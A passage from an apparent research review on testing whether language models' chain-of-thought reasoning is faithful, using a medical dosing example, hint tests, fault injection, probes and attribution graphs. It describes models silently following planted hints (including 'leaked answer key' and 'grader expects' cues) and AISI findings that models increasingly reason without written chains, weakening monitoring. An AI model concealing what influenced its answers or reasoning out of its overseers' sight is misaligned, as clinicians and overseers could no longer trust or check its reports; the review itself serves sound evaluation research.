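In *Evaluating Reasoning Faithfulness in Medical Vision-Language Models using Multimodal Perturbations*, Moll, Graf and colleagues (2026) changed both the images and the text in questions about chest X-rays. They tested six models and scored each explanation on clinical fidelity, causal attribution (whether it credits what influenced the answer) and whether it expressed the right amount of confidence.

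Commercial models scored 25.0% on attribution and open models 1.4%, even though some open models answered just as accurately. Their clinical fidelity scores were much closer, at 36.1% and 31.7%. Changes to the text affected the explanations more than changes to the image. Some explanations acknowledged a planted cue but still were not properly grounded in the case, so mentioning a cue is not enough to make an explanation reliable.

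Moll and colleagues compared their automatic scores with the ratings of four radiologists. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which shows how similarly two raters rank the same items and equals 1 when the rankings are identical. Agreement was strong for attribution (0.67) and moderate for fidelity (0.39). It was only 0.09 for confidence, but the radiologists also agreed poorly with one another when rating confidence.

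Zhu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing and Evaluating Clinical Reasoning Trajectories for Medical Agent*, provide a more varied list of faults to plant in a medical chain. They start from a model's structured reasoning and corrupt it in seven ways:

| Fault | How they create it |
|---|---|
| Irrelevant steps | Insert steps from another question |
| Wrong order | Shuffle some of the steps |
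| Wrong number | Multiply values by a random factor from 2 to 10 |
| Missing key point | Delete critical steps, but keep at least half the chain |
| Unrelated reasoning | Replace steps with those from another question |
| Bad beginning | Put wrong steps before the correct chain |
| Bad ending | Put wrong steps after the correct chain |

Zhu and colleagues had a language model, Qwen3-8B, score the quality of each corrupted chain, rather than having a model continue from these faults. Irrelevant or unrelated steps lowered the score by 27% to 51%, while wrong numbers and missing key points lowered it by only 4% to 7%.

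They conclude that chains are more fragile to changes in structure than to a single wrong fact. The result could equally come from a weakness in the judge. Multiplying a dose by ten leaves the prose coherent but could kill the patient, and a judge that lowers its score by only a few per cent for such an error is a poor guide to safety. This weakness is avoidable, since Zheng and colleagues' verifier caught nearly all the wrong quantities in its test.

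The list would still be useful for forced continuation. A tester could cut off the enoxaparin chain after a tenfold error in the patient's weight, or remove the kidney calculation, and see what dose the model gives.

### Edits that should or should not change the answer

A patient's race should usually make no difference to an exam answer. *Beyond Accuracy* (Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi, 2026) tested six models on 150 MedQA questions, with and without a short description of the patient's race and sex at the start. The models' answers changed in 20.3% of 5,400 comparisons. The medical model MedGemma 27B had the lowest rate, at 16.0%.

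This probably overstates the effect of race and sex. The description gave an age of 45 whenever a question did not open with the patient's age, even if the patient was a newborn. Xu and colleagues' results also suggest that almost any added sentence can change some answers. A neutral description, such as "a 45-year-old patient", would have helped separate these effects.

Purkayastha and colleagues also asked the models to make the smallest realistic change to a case that would make a different answer correct. In one successful attempt, the question asked for the first dose of heparin, another blood thinner, for a 50 kg patient. MedGemma changed the weight to 100 kg, which doubled the correct dose from 1,500 to 3,000 units. Only 25.3% of the 900 attempts succeeded. Language models judged whether the changes were plausible, and no clinician checked them. GPT-4o-mini, one of the six models tested,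 made 837 of the 900 judgments, including some on its own attempts.

Medical experts can instead write pairs of cases in which a small difference changes the diagnosis. *MamaBench* (Adewuyi, Sotome and colleagues, 2026) contains 217 such pairs about mothers, babies and children. Each case is free text in the words of a patient or parent, and the model has to name the diagnosis without a list of options. The researchers report how often a model gets the edited case wrong after getting the original right.

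| Model | Original case right | Both cases right | Edited case wrong after original right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.0% | 60.8% | 25.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 77.4% | 57.6% | 25.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 76.0% | 45.6% | 40.0% |
| GLM-5 | 54.8% | 27.2% | 50.4% |

Adewuyi and colleagues attribute these failures to "diagnostic fixation", in which a model keeps the original diagnosis after the facts change. But their measure counts any wrong diagnosis of the edited case, and the edited cases may be harder. Their detailed results for GPT-4o with a system that retrieves medical references allow a rough check. It got 60 of the 167 edited cases wrong when it had diagnosed the original correctly, and 18 of the 50 when it had not, which is 36% in both groups. If fixation were the main cause, failures should be more common after a correct original diagnosis, although those pairs may also have been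 easier, which could hide the difference.

*MedEinst* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter measure that counts a failure only when the model gives the original diagnosis for the edited case. Its 5,383 pairs of original and edited cases cover 49 diseases. Four physicians reviewed 1,500 of the pairs and judged 96.1% valid. In more than 35% of its errors, GPT-5 completely ignored the symptoms that distinguished the two diseases.

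These pairs solve one problem with the multiple-choice audits, because the correct answer does change. But they mainly test the answer, and a wrong diagnosis does not show whether the model's chain of reasoning contributed to it. *MamaReason* (2026) begins to address this by comparing direct answers to the MamaBench cases with answers given after reasoning. If a model reaches its length limit before giving a diagnosis, the researchers end the reasoning and request an answer, so that they do not mistake an unfinished chain for a wrong diagnosis.

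The obvious next test is to corrupt the chain on free-text cases. Searches of research preprints up to December 2026 found no study that did this, and no medical chain-corruption test on models released in the second half of 2026. In their October review, Jiang and colleagues likewise found only the study by Afolabi and colleagues, which used multiple-choice questions. Xu and colleagues name short-answer cases as the natural next step for their method. All the models in the Afolabi and Xu studies came out in 2025 or earlier, so their rates may not apply to the models hospitals can buy now.

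## Planting a hint to see whether the model mentions it

Editing a chain of reasoning or a patient's details can show what an answer depends on. A hint test checks whether the chain leaves out something that influenced the answer. The tester plants a hint pointing to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the tester knows that the hint influenced the model and that a complete chain would mention it.

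### How the test works

In the enoxaparin case, the correct option is 60 mg once daily. The test has four steps:

1. Ask the model the question without a cue and record its answer.
2. Add a cue to a wrong answer, such as "A senior haematologist recommends 60 mg twice daily", and ask again.
3. Keep the case only if the answer has changed and now matches the cue.
4. Read the chain from the second run and decide whether it acknowledges the cue.

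After many questions, the tester calculates

$$\text{acknowledgement rate} = \frac{\text{kept cases in which the chain acknowledges the cue}}{\text{all kept cases}}.$$

Papers often call this the faithfulness rate, although a chain that omits an influence is, strictly speaking, incomplete. Suppose the tester runs 200 dosing questions:

| Result after adding the cue | Questions |
|---|---|
| The answer stays the same | 160 |
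| The answer changes, but not to the cued option | 10 |
| The answer moves to the cued option, and the chain acknowledges the cue | 12 |
| The answer moves to the cued option, and the chain does not acknowledge the cue | 18 |

The model mentions the hint in 12 of the 30 cases the tester keeps, so the acknowledgement rate is 40%. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 25% to 58%.

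Some of the 30 answers may also have changed by chance. If 2% of the 200 answers would have moved to the same wrong option without the cue, the cue did not cause four of the 30 changes. Leaving those four out would raise the rate to 12/26, or 46%, if none of them mentioned the cue. The tester can estimate this effect by running each question with a neutral sentence, such as "A senior haematologist has reviewed the patient". Medical tests particularly need this control because Xu and colleagues found that an irrelevant sentence could change a fifth of a model's answers.

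### Results from 12 open models

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) traces the method to Turpin and colleagues, who in 2023 gave models worked examples in which the position of the right answer followed a pattern, or attributed an answer to an authority. These cues swayed the models' answers, but the models didn't mention them in their reasoning. In 2025 Anthropic tried six kinds of hint on two reasoning models. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. With training that rewarded correct answers, the rate of acknowledgement rose only modestly before levelling off.

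Young repeated Anthropic's test on 12 reasoning models with published weights, ranging from 7 billion to 685 billion parameters. The 498 multiple-choice questions came from MMLU and from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. For each question, Young chose one wrong answer at random and used it for all six hints. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether each reasoning chain relied on the hint, for every hint but one. That hint only reordered the options, and it changed just 186 answers.

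| Hint | What the prompt claims | Answers that moved to it, out of 5,976 | Chains that acknowledged it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unethical information | Someone got this answer from the key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% |
| Grader | The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Metadata | A data tag gives this as the correct answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| Expert opinion | A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
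| Consistency | The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |

Overall, 69.7% of the chains acknowledged the hint, ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged it 74.8% of the time, almost twice its rate in Anthropic's study. Young suggests three reasons for the increase: more explicit hints, a possible update to the model, and a broader definition of acknowledgement. The unethical hint, for example, told the model to use the leaked answer, which makes a mention more likely.

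Larger models did not consistently acknowledge hints more often. QwQ-32B acknowledged 56.3% of hints and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think acknowledged 81.0%, though both have 32 billion parameters. Young concludes that training method and model family matter more than size. That may be right, but 12 models that differ in many ways are too few to separate these causes.

The acknowledgement rate also omits how often a model follows hints in the first place. Young's counts make it possible to calculate how often each model followed one of the five worded hints silently:

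| Model | Answer moved to the hint | Acknowledged it when this happened | Moved without acknowledgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 36% | 89.9% | 4% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 22% | 73.1% | 6% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 25% | 39.7% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 53% | 68.3% | 17% |
| QwQ-32B | 39% | 56.3% | 17% |

Seed-1.6-Flash had the lowest acknowledgement rate, but Qwen3.5-27B followed hints without mentioning them slightly more often because it followed so many hints overall. The last column is more useful to a hospital because it estimates how often a bad cue would change the answer without a reader of the chain noticing.

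Many clinicians see only a model's final answer, where acknowledgements of a hint are much rarer than in the reasoning. In a rougher count based on keywords, Young found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young interprets the gap as systematic suppression. A simpler explanation is that the prompt told the models to select exactly one answer, so there was little reason for the final answers to repeat the reasoning.

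### Hints in a patient's record

Several of these hints have close equivalents in a hospital. A consultant's opinion resembles the professor's, and a plan copied from last week's notes resembles the claim about an earlier answer. Models acknowledged those two kinds of hint least often in their reasoning. Young used exam questions, so the rates may differ for real records. There are fewer medical results, but Afolabi and colleagues found that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro never mentioned a planted answer in their short explanations.

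A clinical hint test also needs a cue that is clearly wrong, because a consultant's recommendation is legitimate evidence and a model may be right to give it some weight. In the enoxaparin case, the recommendation of 60 mg twice daily conflicts with the patient's creatinine and the drug label, so the tester can say the model should have rejected it. If the consultant had mentioned that the creatinine result came from another patient, following the advice could have been correct.

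Errors in published answer keys can cause the same difficulty. Young cites an estimate that about 6.7% of MMLU's answers are wrong, with errors concentrated in virology, professional medicine and college mathematics. Young argues that these errors do not affect the acknowledgement rate, because a model should disclose a hint whether or not it leads to the right answer. But when the key is wrong, the planted "wrong" answer may be correct, and a model could switch to it just by reasoning better on the second run.

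Correct hints are worth testing too. Young describes a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles. The model acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. If medical models behave similarly, one might present a correct dose as its own calculation when it took the dose from a pharmacist's note. A doctor who counted the model's reasoning as a second, independent opinion would then be too confident in the dose.

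Models can also write unfaithful chains without a planted cue, as Arcuschin and colleagues found in work that Young cites. A tester can look for these by asking a comparison both ways. Suppose a model answers "no" when asked whether patient A's creatinine clearance is lower than patient B's, and "no" again when asked whether B's is lower than A's. If the two clearances differ, one answer must be wrong. If each chain also gives a fluent calculation that supports "no", a bias toward that word may have shaped the reasoning. An arithmetic mistake could produce the same answers, so the tester would need to repeat the questions and look for a consistent bias.

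### What counts as acknowledging a hint

Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, applied three methods to the same 10,276 cases in which a hint had moved the answer:

| Method | How it decides | Chains counted as acknowledging the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Keywords | Searches for phrases such as "the professor suggested" | 74.4% |
| Keywords, then three model judges | Sends chains with no matching phrase to a majority vote | 82.6% |
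| Claude Sonnet 4 | Judges whether the hint served as a reason for the answer | 69.7% |

The 74.4% figure doesn't match the paper's keyword results for each type of hint, which average about 82%, so at least one set of figures must be wrong. The other two overall rates do match their breakdowns.

The choice of scoring method also changed how the models ranked. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of 12 under the combined method, with 98.9%, but seventh under Claude Sonnet 4, with 68.3%. OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth to third. A hospital that chose a model by its published faithfulness score could therefore choose a different one depending on the scoring method.

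Most of the disagreement involved the professor's opinion. The combined method counted 97.3% of those chains as acknowledging the hint, while Claude Sonnet 4 counted 53.9%. In 883 cases only the combined method counted an acknowledgement, and in 2 cases only Claude Sonnet 4 did. Cohen's kappa was 0.06, barely better than chance, compared with 0.42 for the grader hint.

In a typical disputed chain, the model mentions that the professor suggested B, analyses the chemistry, and then writes that it "also" arrives at B. The keyword search counts this as a mention of the hint, but Claude Sonnet 4 treats the analysis as the real reason for the answer and finds no acknowledgement that the hint mattered. Young considers both readings defensible because the search checks for mention of the hint, while Claude Sonnet 4 checks for dependence on it.

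The two readings correspond roughly to completeness and faithfulness. The disputed chain mentions the professor, so it is complete in that respect. But the model chose a different answer before it saw the hint, so describing its analysis as independent is probably misleading. The distinction matters in the enoxaparin case. If the chain mentions the haematologist's advice but presents 60 mg twice daily as an independent conclusion, the reader at least knows about the advice, but may think that two separate assessments agree.

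The methods have other weaknesses. The three judges saw at most 4,000 characters of each chain, but one model's median chain had 3,818 tokens, or very roughly 15,000 characters. The judges could have missed a mention of the hint that came only near the end. Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes counted a very vague remark, such as that an answer fitted "the expected format", as an acknowledgement of the metadata hint. No humans labelled the chains, so the study can show that the methods disagree but not which is most accurate.

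Young recommends that researchers publish their full scoring instructions, use at least two methods and report a range. For these models the range would be 69.7% to 82.6%. The cost is small, since Claude Sonnet 4 judged all 10,276 cases for $48.99.

### Unfaithful or only incomplete

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* raises a different objection, that hint tests count incomplete chains as unfaithful. Suppose the haematologist's advice makes the model look for reasons to give the higher dose, and it decides that the raised creatinine is probably temporary. If that judgement then determines the dose, the chain reports a real part of the reasoning but not what prompted it. A hint test gives this chain the same result as an unfaithful one, in which the model simply copied the advice and invented the argument about creatinine.

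The paper first reproduces the usual finding with three small models, of 3 to 8 billion parameters, answering questions about science and general knowledge. In every setting, when a hint changed the answer, at least 80% of chains did not mention it. The researchers then ran the filler test, replacing each chain that had not mentioned the hint with dots and leaving the hint in the question. In many settings more than 20% of the answers changed, and in one setting 60% did.

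Those chains clearly affected the answers, but a chain can affect an answer and still be misleading about where its argument came from. The researchers also used causal mediation analysis, which separates a hint's direct effect from its effect through the chain, and found that part of the effect could pass through chains that didn't mention the hint.

Their main test of incompleteness uses repeated sampling. They ran each hinted question 128 times and kept the runs in which the answer moved to the hint. If $n$ runs remain and $c$ of them mention the hint, the chance that at least one of $k$ randomly chosen runs mentions it is

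$$\text{faithful@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k},$$

which they average over all the questions. They reason that a model that really used the hint should mention it in some runs even if it leaves it out of others. If the chains were truly unfaithful, more runs would not help.

The result depended on the hint. When the hint was a professor's opinion, Gemma 3 4B reached nearly 90% with 16 runs, while the two Llama models rose more slowly and stayed below 50%. When the hint was a metadata tag or black squares marking the suggested option, extra runs made almost no difference to any of the three models. Of two larger models tested, Llama 3.3 70B behaved much like the small ones, while the reasoning model Qwen3-32B improved with all three hints, but less with the tag and the squares.

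The professor hint therefore fits their explanation best, and the other two hints give it little support outside Qwen3-32B. Even the professor result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the measure rises with the number of runs, $k$, whenever a model mentions the hint occasionally. If 4 of 40 runs mention it, the measure is 10% for one run and 88% for 16. It would rise the same way if the model were faithful in a tenth of its runs and unfaithful in the rest.

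The researchers reply to this objection that if faithful runs occurred at random, the curves for all the hints should rise in similar ways and differ only in their starting points. But a starting point close to zero is enough to make a curve look flat. If a model mentions the metadata tag in one run out of 1,000, the chance that at least one of 16 runs mentions it is still only about 1.6%. The different curves may therefore show only that models sometimes mention professors and almost never mention tags.

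The judge that detected mentions was also inaccurate. By the researchers' labels, only 36% of the chains it marked as mentioning the hint did so, and it found 31% of the true mentions. Repeated runs make false positives more likely. If a judge wrongly found a mention in 3% of chains that didn't mention the hint, it would have a 39% chance of making that mistake at least once over 16 such chains.

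The distinction between incomplete and unfaithful chains matters to a developer who wants to know how a model works or how to train it. It helps a doctor less, because a doctor normally reads one chain, not 16. If that chain omits the haematologist's advice, the doctor doesn't know to question that advice, whatever the reason for the omission. A hospital could run the model several times and check every chain for a mention, but the results for tags and black squares suggest that this would miss some influences almost every time.

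### Reasoning that is never written down

A chain can only reveal reasoning that the model writes, and some new models can do a great deal without writing. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models before their release, warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that help people oversee these systems are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI expected.

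In one of AISI's tests, models had to solve mathematics problems without writing out their working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). The best earlier model managed only problems that would take about 6 minutes. Both times are estimates of difficulty for a person, not of how long the model took.

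An outside test in September 2026, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, reached a similar but much less certain figure. The researchers told the model to answer immediately and confirmed that it used no hidden reasoning tokens. They estimate that it could solve half of the tasks that take a person 15 to 40 minutes. Their tests were almost too easy for the model, which scored at least 98% on ten of them, so they had to add ten imaginary, harder tests and assume that it would fail them all. Without that assumption, the estimate would have been 150 minutes.

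The plain accuracy scores don't depend on the imaginary tests. GPT-6 Astra answered 89% of GPQA Diamond questions correctly without writing any reasoning, compared with 64% for the earlier GPT-5.5. The most accurate of the 12 models in Young's hint test also scored 89% on that set, but it used a full chain of thought.

The same researchers found a sign that the model can use extra text to do more computation, whatever the text contains. When they added a meaningless count from 1 to 500 to the end of each competition mathematics problem, accuracy rose by about 12 percentage points. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues had found no such benefit from adding rows of dots. The gain was much smaller on GPQA Diamond, and on one test the filler made the model less accurate.

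OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that models reason better without a chain when their base model, the version trained only to predict text, has lower perplexity. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. A perplexity of 8 means that, on average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between eight equally likely tokens. Some changes to a model's architecture also improve its reasoning without a chain.

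This suggests that the ability will keep growing, because developers reduce perplexity to make their models more capable. In the forum post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence of the link and asks all the leading developers to publish their own figures.

None of these tests used patients' records, and a model that can solve a problem without writing out its reasoning may still rely on that reasoning when it does write it out. But a pharmacist could work out the enoxaparin dose in a few minutes, using one short calculation and one rule from the drug label. A model like GPT-6 Astra could probably work out the dose, or settle on the haematologist's suggestion, before it wrote the first step.

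A clinician can still use the chain to check the advice by recalculating the clearance of 25 mL/min and comparing the dose with the label. But if the chain doesn't mention the haematologist's note, the clinician can't safely infer that the model ignored it. To find out, someone has to delete the note and rerun the model, preferably several times.

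## Comparing the written reasoning with the model's internal computation

Rerunning the model without the haematologist's note can show whether the note affected the dose, but not whether the written steps produced that dose. To investigate that, testers compare the steps with the model's internal computation.

### What tests on text leave open

Deleting a step removes it only from the text. Suppose a tester deletes the sentence "the label recommends once-daily dosing below 30 mL/min" from the enoxaparin chain. If the model learned this rule in training, it can still apply it, so an unchanged dose does not show that the rule was irrelevant. *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps* (Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) raises this objection to tests that edit only the chain. The paper adds that a planted mistake can make the written reasoning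 seem more influential than it usually is, because the model may follow the mistake instead of its usual reasoning.

*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* acknowledges a similar limit. Its tests measure whether the written reasoning constrains the answer, but not whether that reasoning reflects the computation that came before it.

A tester with access to the model itself can also work with its weights and activations. The tester can change the weights to remove or replace information stored in them. The activations are the numbers that each layer computes as the model processes a text, and the tester can record them, alter them or copy them from one run to another.

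### Unlearning a single step

Tutek and colleagues remove a step from the model's knowledge instead of its text. Their method has four stages:

1. The model answers a multiple-choice question with a chain, and the researchers split the chain into sentences.
2. They briefly retrain a copy of the model to make one sentence less likely, and change only the part of each layer that earlier research links to stored facts.
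3. They check that the copy still answers other questions as before.
4. They ask the original and the copy for an answer without a chain. If the two answers differ for any sentence, they count the whole chain as faithful.

They applied this to four models with up to 8 billion parameters and four question sets. Unlearning lowered the probability of the target sentences by an average of 19% to 72%, depending on the model and question set. The side effects were small. The copies gave the same answers as the originals to about 95% or more of the other questions, and their accuracy on MMLU fell by at most 0.3 points.

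Unlearning changed the answer for 22% to 71% of chains. In 12 of the 16 combinations of model and question set, it did so more often than planting a mistake in the text. For one Llama model on school science questions, the rates were 40% for unlearning and 16% for planted mistakes. Tests that edit only the text may therefore miss chains that contain knowledge the model relied on.

Some of the unlearned sentences state the answer, which weakens the test. Making the model less likely to write "so the answer is B" could also make it less likely to choose B, whether or not it had reasoned that way. A changed answer is better evidence that the model used a sentence when that sentence states a fact without naming an option.

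An unchanged answer is harder to interpret because the unlearning may have failed, the model may have had another valid way to reach the same answer, or the written reasoning may have been unfaithful. Tutek and colleagues therefore treat their rates as a lower bound on faithfulness.

In 100 examples, people also rated how strongly individual steps supported the model's answer. Their ratings correlated only weakly (0.15) with the effect of unlearning each step. The step a clinician finds most convincing may therefore not be the one that influenced the model's answer.

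In the enoxaparin case, a developer could try to make the model unlearn the label's threshold of 30 mL/min, which it may have memorized. The method would not work for the creatinine of 2.0, because it comes from the patient's record. Calculating the clearance would also be a poor target, because arithmetic is harder to unlearn than facts, which is partly why Tutek and colleagues chose language questions.

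### Separating direct and indirect effects

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* uses causal mediation analysis to separate a hint's direct effect on the answer from its indirect effect through the chain of thought. The method combines prompts and chains of thought from different runs.

Let $x$ be the question and $x_h$ the same question with a hint. Let $c$ be the chain that the model writes without the hint and $c_h$ the chain it writes with it. If $p_h$ is the probability of the hinted answer, then, averaged over the questions,

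$$\text{direct effect} = \mathbb{E}\left[p_h(x_h, c) - p_h(x, c)\right]$$

$$\text{indirect effect} = \mathbb{E}\left[p_h(x, c_h) - p_h(x, c)\right].$$

The first formula adds the hint but keeps the old chain. The second leaves the hint out but uses the chain that the model wrote after seeing it. With the haematologist's note as the hint, a single case might give these results:

| Prompt | Chain | Probability of 60 mg twice daily |
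|---|---|---|
| Without the note | Written without the note | 5% |
| With the note | Written without the note | 25% |
| Without the note | Written with the note | 65% |

The direct effect is 20 percentage points and the indirect effect is 60. These effects may not add up to the note's total effect, because the note and the chain can strengthen or weaken each other's influence.

The researchers applied this analysis to chains that never mentioned the hint. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the indirect effect was clearly different from zero for all three small models on all three question sets. The direct effect was generally larger with the metadata tag, which gives the answer outright, while the indirect effect was generally larger with the black squares. For the reasoning model Qwen3-32B, the indirect effect of the tag was negative, so the chains it wrote after seeing the tag made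 the tagged answer less likely.

The paper draws too strong a conclusion when it takes a positive indirect effect as evidence that the model did not merely invent these chains afterwards to justify an answer. Suppose the model chooses the haematologist's dose at once and then writes a chain that ends "so 60 mg twice daily". If a tester puts this chain into a prompt without the note, the chain will probably raise the probability of that dose. The indirect effect would be large even though the chain had played no part in the original decision.

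The same paper looks for traces of the hint inside the model with the "logit lens", which converts activations from intermediate layers into a ranking of words. Words such as "Stanford" or "professor" ranked among the top five at some points even when they never appeared in the written reasoning. This often happened near "answer" or "however", or at the start of a numbered step. The result suggests that the model was still processing the hint as it wrote, but does not show that those activations affected the answer.

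### Probes and steering

A probe is a small classifier that predicts something about a model from its activations. For example, a developer might train one to predict whether the model will follow a wrong creatinine value or recover from it.

*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* tests this idea on Gemma, using activations from just before, at and just after each corrupted step. The best probe for detecting propagation was right 86.2% of the time. The best probe for distinguishing all three responses (bypass, correction and propagation) was right 75.3% of the time, only 8.1 points better than always guessing the most common response.

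An earlier version of the three-way probe had reached 99.9% accuracy, but its training labels came from simple rules that partly reflected the type of error the researchers had planted, and the probe had learned to recognize that type. With labels from a language model, accuracy dropped to 75.0%. The researchers also compared the bypass probe with human labels for 198 continuations. The probe matched 66.7% of the labels, while always guessing "bypass" would have matched 60.6%.

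These probes would be hard to use as an alarm in a hospital. They read activations at the corrupted step, so the developer would have to know which step contained the error, or run the probe at every step and accept more false alarms.

The researchers then tried to change the model's behaviour by steering, which means adding a chosen pattern to the activations while the model writes. They used the pattern that the probe associated with propagation. In 11,556 generations, adding or subtracting this pattern did not reliably change the response at any strength they tried. Combining eight patterns worked better, but even the strongest setting changed only 14 of 57 propagation cases. The developer of a dosing model therefore could not assume that a probe that detects error-following can also be used to stop it.

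A probe can fail as a control because a model's activations may contain information that doesn't affect its answer. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) notes that its own probes test whether a model represents information, not whether the model uses it.

Copying activations between runs tests their effect more directly. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) takes activations from a run in which the model writes a chain of thought and inserts them, one at a time, into a run in which it answers immediately. This recovered the answer for 17% of the activations from Llama 3.1 8B and 28% of those from Qwen 2.5 7B. Some activations computed while the model writes a chain therefore carry enough information to change its answer.

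Activations can also suggest when a model settles on an answer. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared this moment with when the written chain reaches the answer, using nine models and seven sets of problems. On average, the two agreed on only 61.9% of steps. Agreement tended to be lower where writing a chain improved accuracy most, so a chain that improves accuracy can still be a poor guide to when the model settled on its answer.

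### Checking steps from a graph of the computation

Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues, most of them at Meta, tried to detect wrong reasoning steps in Llama 3.1 8B from the pattern of computation behind each step (*Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, 2025). They first replaced part of each layer with a transcoder, which imitates that part but uses only a few active features at a time. People can often interpret these features, such as one that is active for multiplication.

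For each step in a chain, they then drew an attribution graph, which maps how the input and the active features contributed to the model's output. They summarized each graph in a set of numbers, such as how many features were active and how densely they were connected. Finally, they trained a classifier to predict from these numbers whether the step was correct.

They measured the classifier's performance with AUROC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen wrong step as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 50%.

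| Task | AUROC, graph method | AUROC, best alternative tested | Correct steps flagged when catching 95% of wrong ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical expressions | 75.9% | 58.8% | 79% |
| Arithmetic | 92.5% | 76.5% | 37% |
| GSM8K word problems | 70.2% | 62.6% | 80% |

The alternatives used the model's output probabilities or simpler summaries of its activations. The comparison did not include a trained step verifier that reads the text, so it does not show that graphs find mistakes better than one would. The last column also shows too many false alarms for clinical use.

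The method transferred poorly between tasks. A classifier trained on arithmetic had an AUROC of only 57.0% on GSM8K. Training on all three tasks raised this to 70.6%, but a hospital would probably still need labelled errors from the kinds of cases it handles.

Graphs can sometimes help a developer fix an error. In one problem, the model had to calculate 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), but it multiplied 7 by 14 before adding the last 7. The graph showed a very active multiplication feature. When Zhao and colleagues switched that feature off at this step, the model added first and reached the correct answer, 147. This is good evidence that the feature contributed to the mistake, although it is only one example.

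The computation required is a serious obstacle, and Zhao and colleagues say that their method needs too much to be a practical verifier. *CodeCircuit* (2026) applies attribution graphs to computer code, using a model with 2 billion parameters. It skips any prompt longer than 550 characters, and a patient's record is usually far longer than that.

Zhao and colleagues' classifier assesses validity by predicting whether a step is correct. Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026) adapted the approach to assess faithfulness in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*. To save computation, they trace only the most informative words in each sentence. They then build one graph of the chain from these traces and another from the model's representations of the written sentences. They consider a chain more likely to be unfaithful when the distance between its two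 graphs is greater.

This method outperformed the alternatives on four datasets from FaithCoT-Bench. However, the benchmark's labels rely on signs of unfaithfulness that people can observe, so Shen and colleagues show that their score agrees with those signs, but not that it finds unfaithful chains that look normal to a reader.

### Testing the measures themselves

To test a measure of faithfulness properly, researchers need cases where they already know why the model gave its answer. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) creates such cases by editing what a model treats as true.

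The researchers make one version of a model treat Berlin as the capital of France and another version treat London as the capital. Both versions should answer "no" to the question "Is Paris the capital of France?", but for different reasons. For the Berlin version, "No, because Berlin is the capital of France" is a faithful explanation, and the same sentence with London is unfaithful. A good measure of faithfulness should score the Berlin explanation higher than the London one for that version.

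The researchers call the success rate over many such pairs "diagnosticity":

$$D = \frac{\text{pairs in which the faithful explanation gets the higher score}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

The baseline is 0.5, the result of choosing at random. The table gives the results for measures that apply to chains, first for Qwen 2.5 7B and then for Gemma 2 9B. CC-SHAP checks whether the same input words contributed to the explanation and to the answer. The other four measures are the early tests that alter the chain.

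| Measure | Facts | Analogies | Counting | Several-step questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early answering | 0.75 / 0.42 | 0.50 / 0.30 | 0.47 / 0.29 | 0.49 / 0.47 |
| Filler | 0.82 / 0.28 | 0.55 / 0.55 | 0.43 / 0.27 | 0.52 / 0.47 |
| Adding a mistake | 0.49 / 0.41 | 0.58 / 0.60 | 0.58 / 0.42 | 0.44 / 0.55 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.56 / 0.56 | 0.56 / 0.51 | 0.61 / 0.58 | 0.51 / 0.54 |
| CC-SHAP | 0.56 / 0.60 | 0.32 / 0.94 | 0.54 / 0.51 | 0.49 / 0.54 |

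Paraphrasing was the most reliable measure, but it was significantly better than chance in only five of the eight comparisons, and never by much. The filler test did very well on factual questions with Qwen and very badly with Gemma. No measure was significantly better than chance on multi-step questions, which are the closest to clinical reasoning.

Most fault-injection tests work by adding a mistake to the reasoning. This method scored between 0.41 and 0.60, so there is little reason to treat a propagation rate as a measure of faithfulness.

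The scores in the table come from versions of the tests that record how far the answer's probability moves. Versions that record only whether the answer changes did much worse. On facts with Qwen, the filler test's score fell from 0.82 to 0.01. These versions often give both explanations the same result, which the formula counts as a failure. A score near zero therefore means that the test rarely distinguishes true explanations from false ones, not that it favours false ones.

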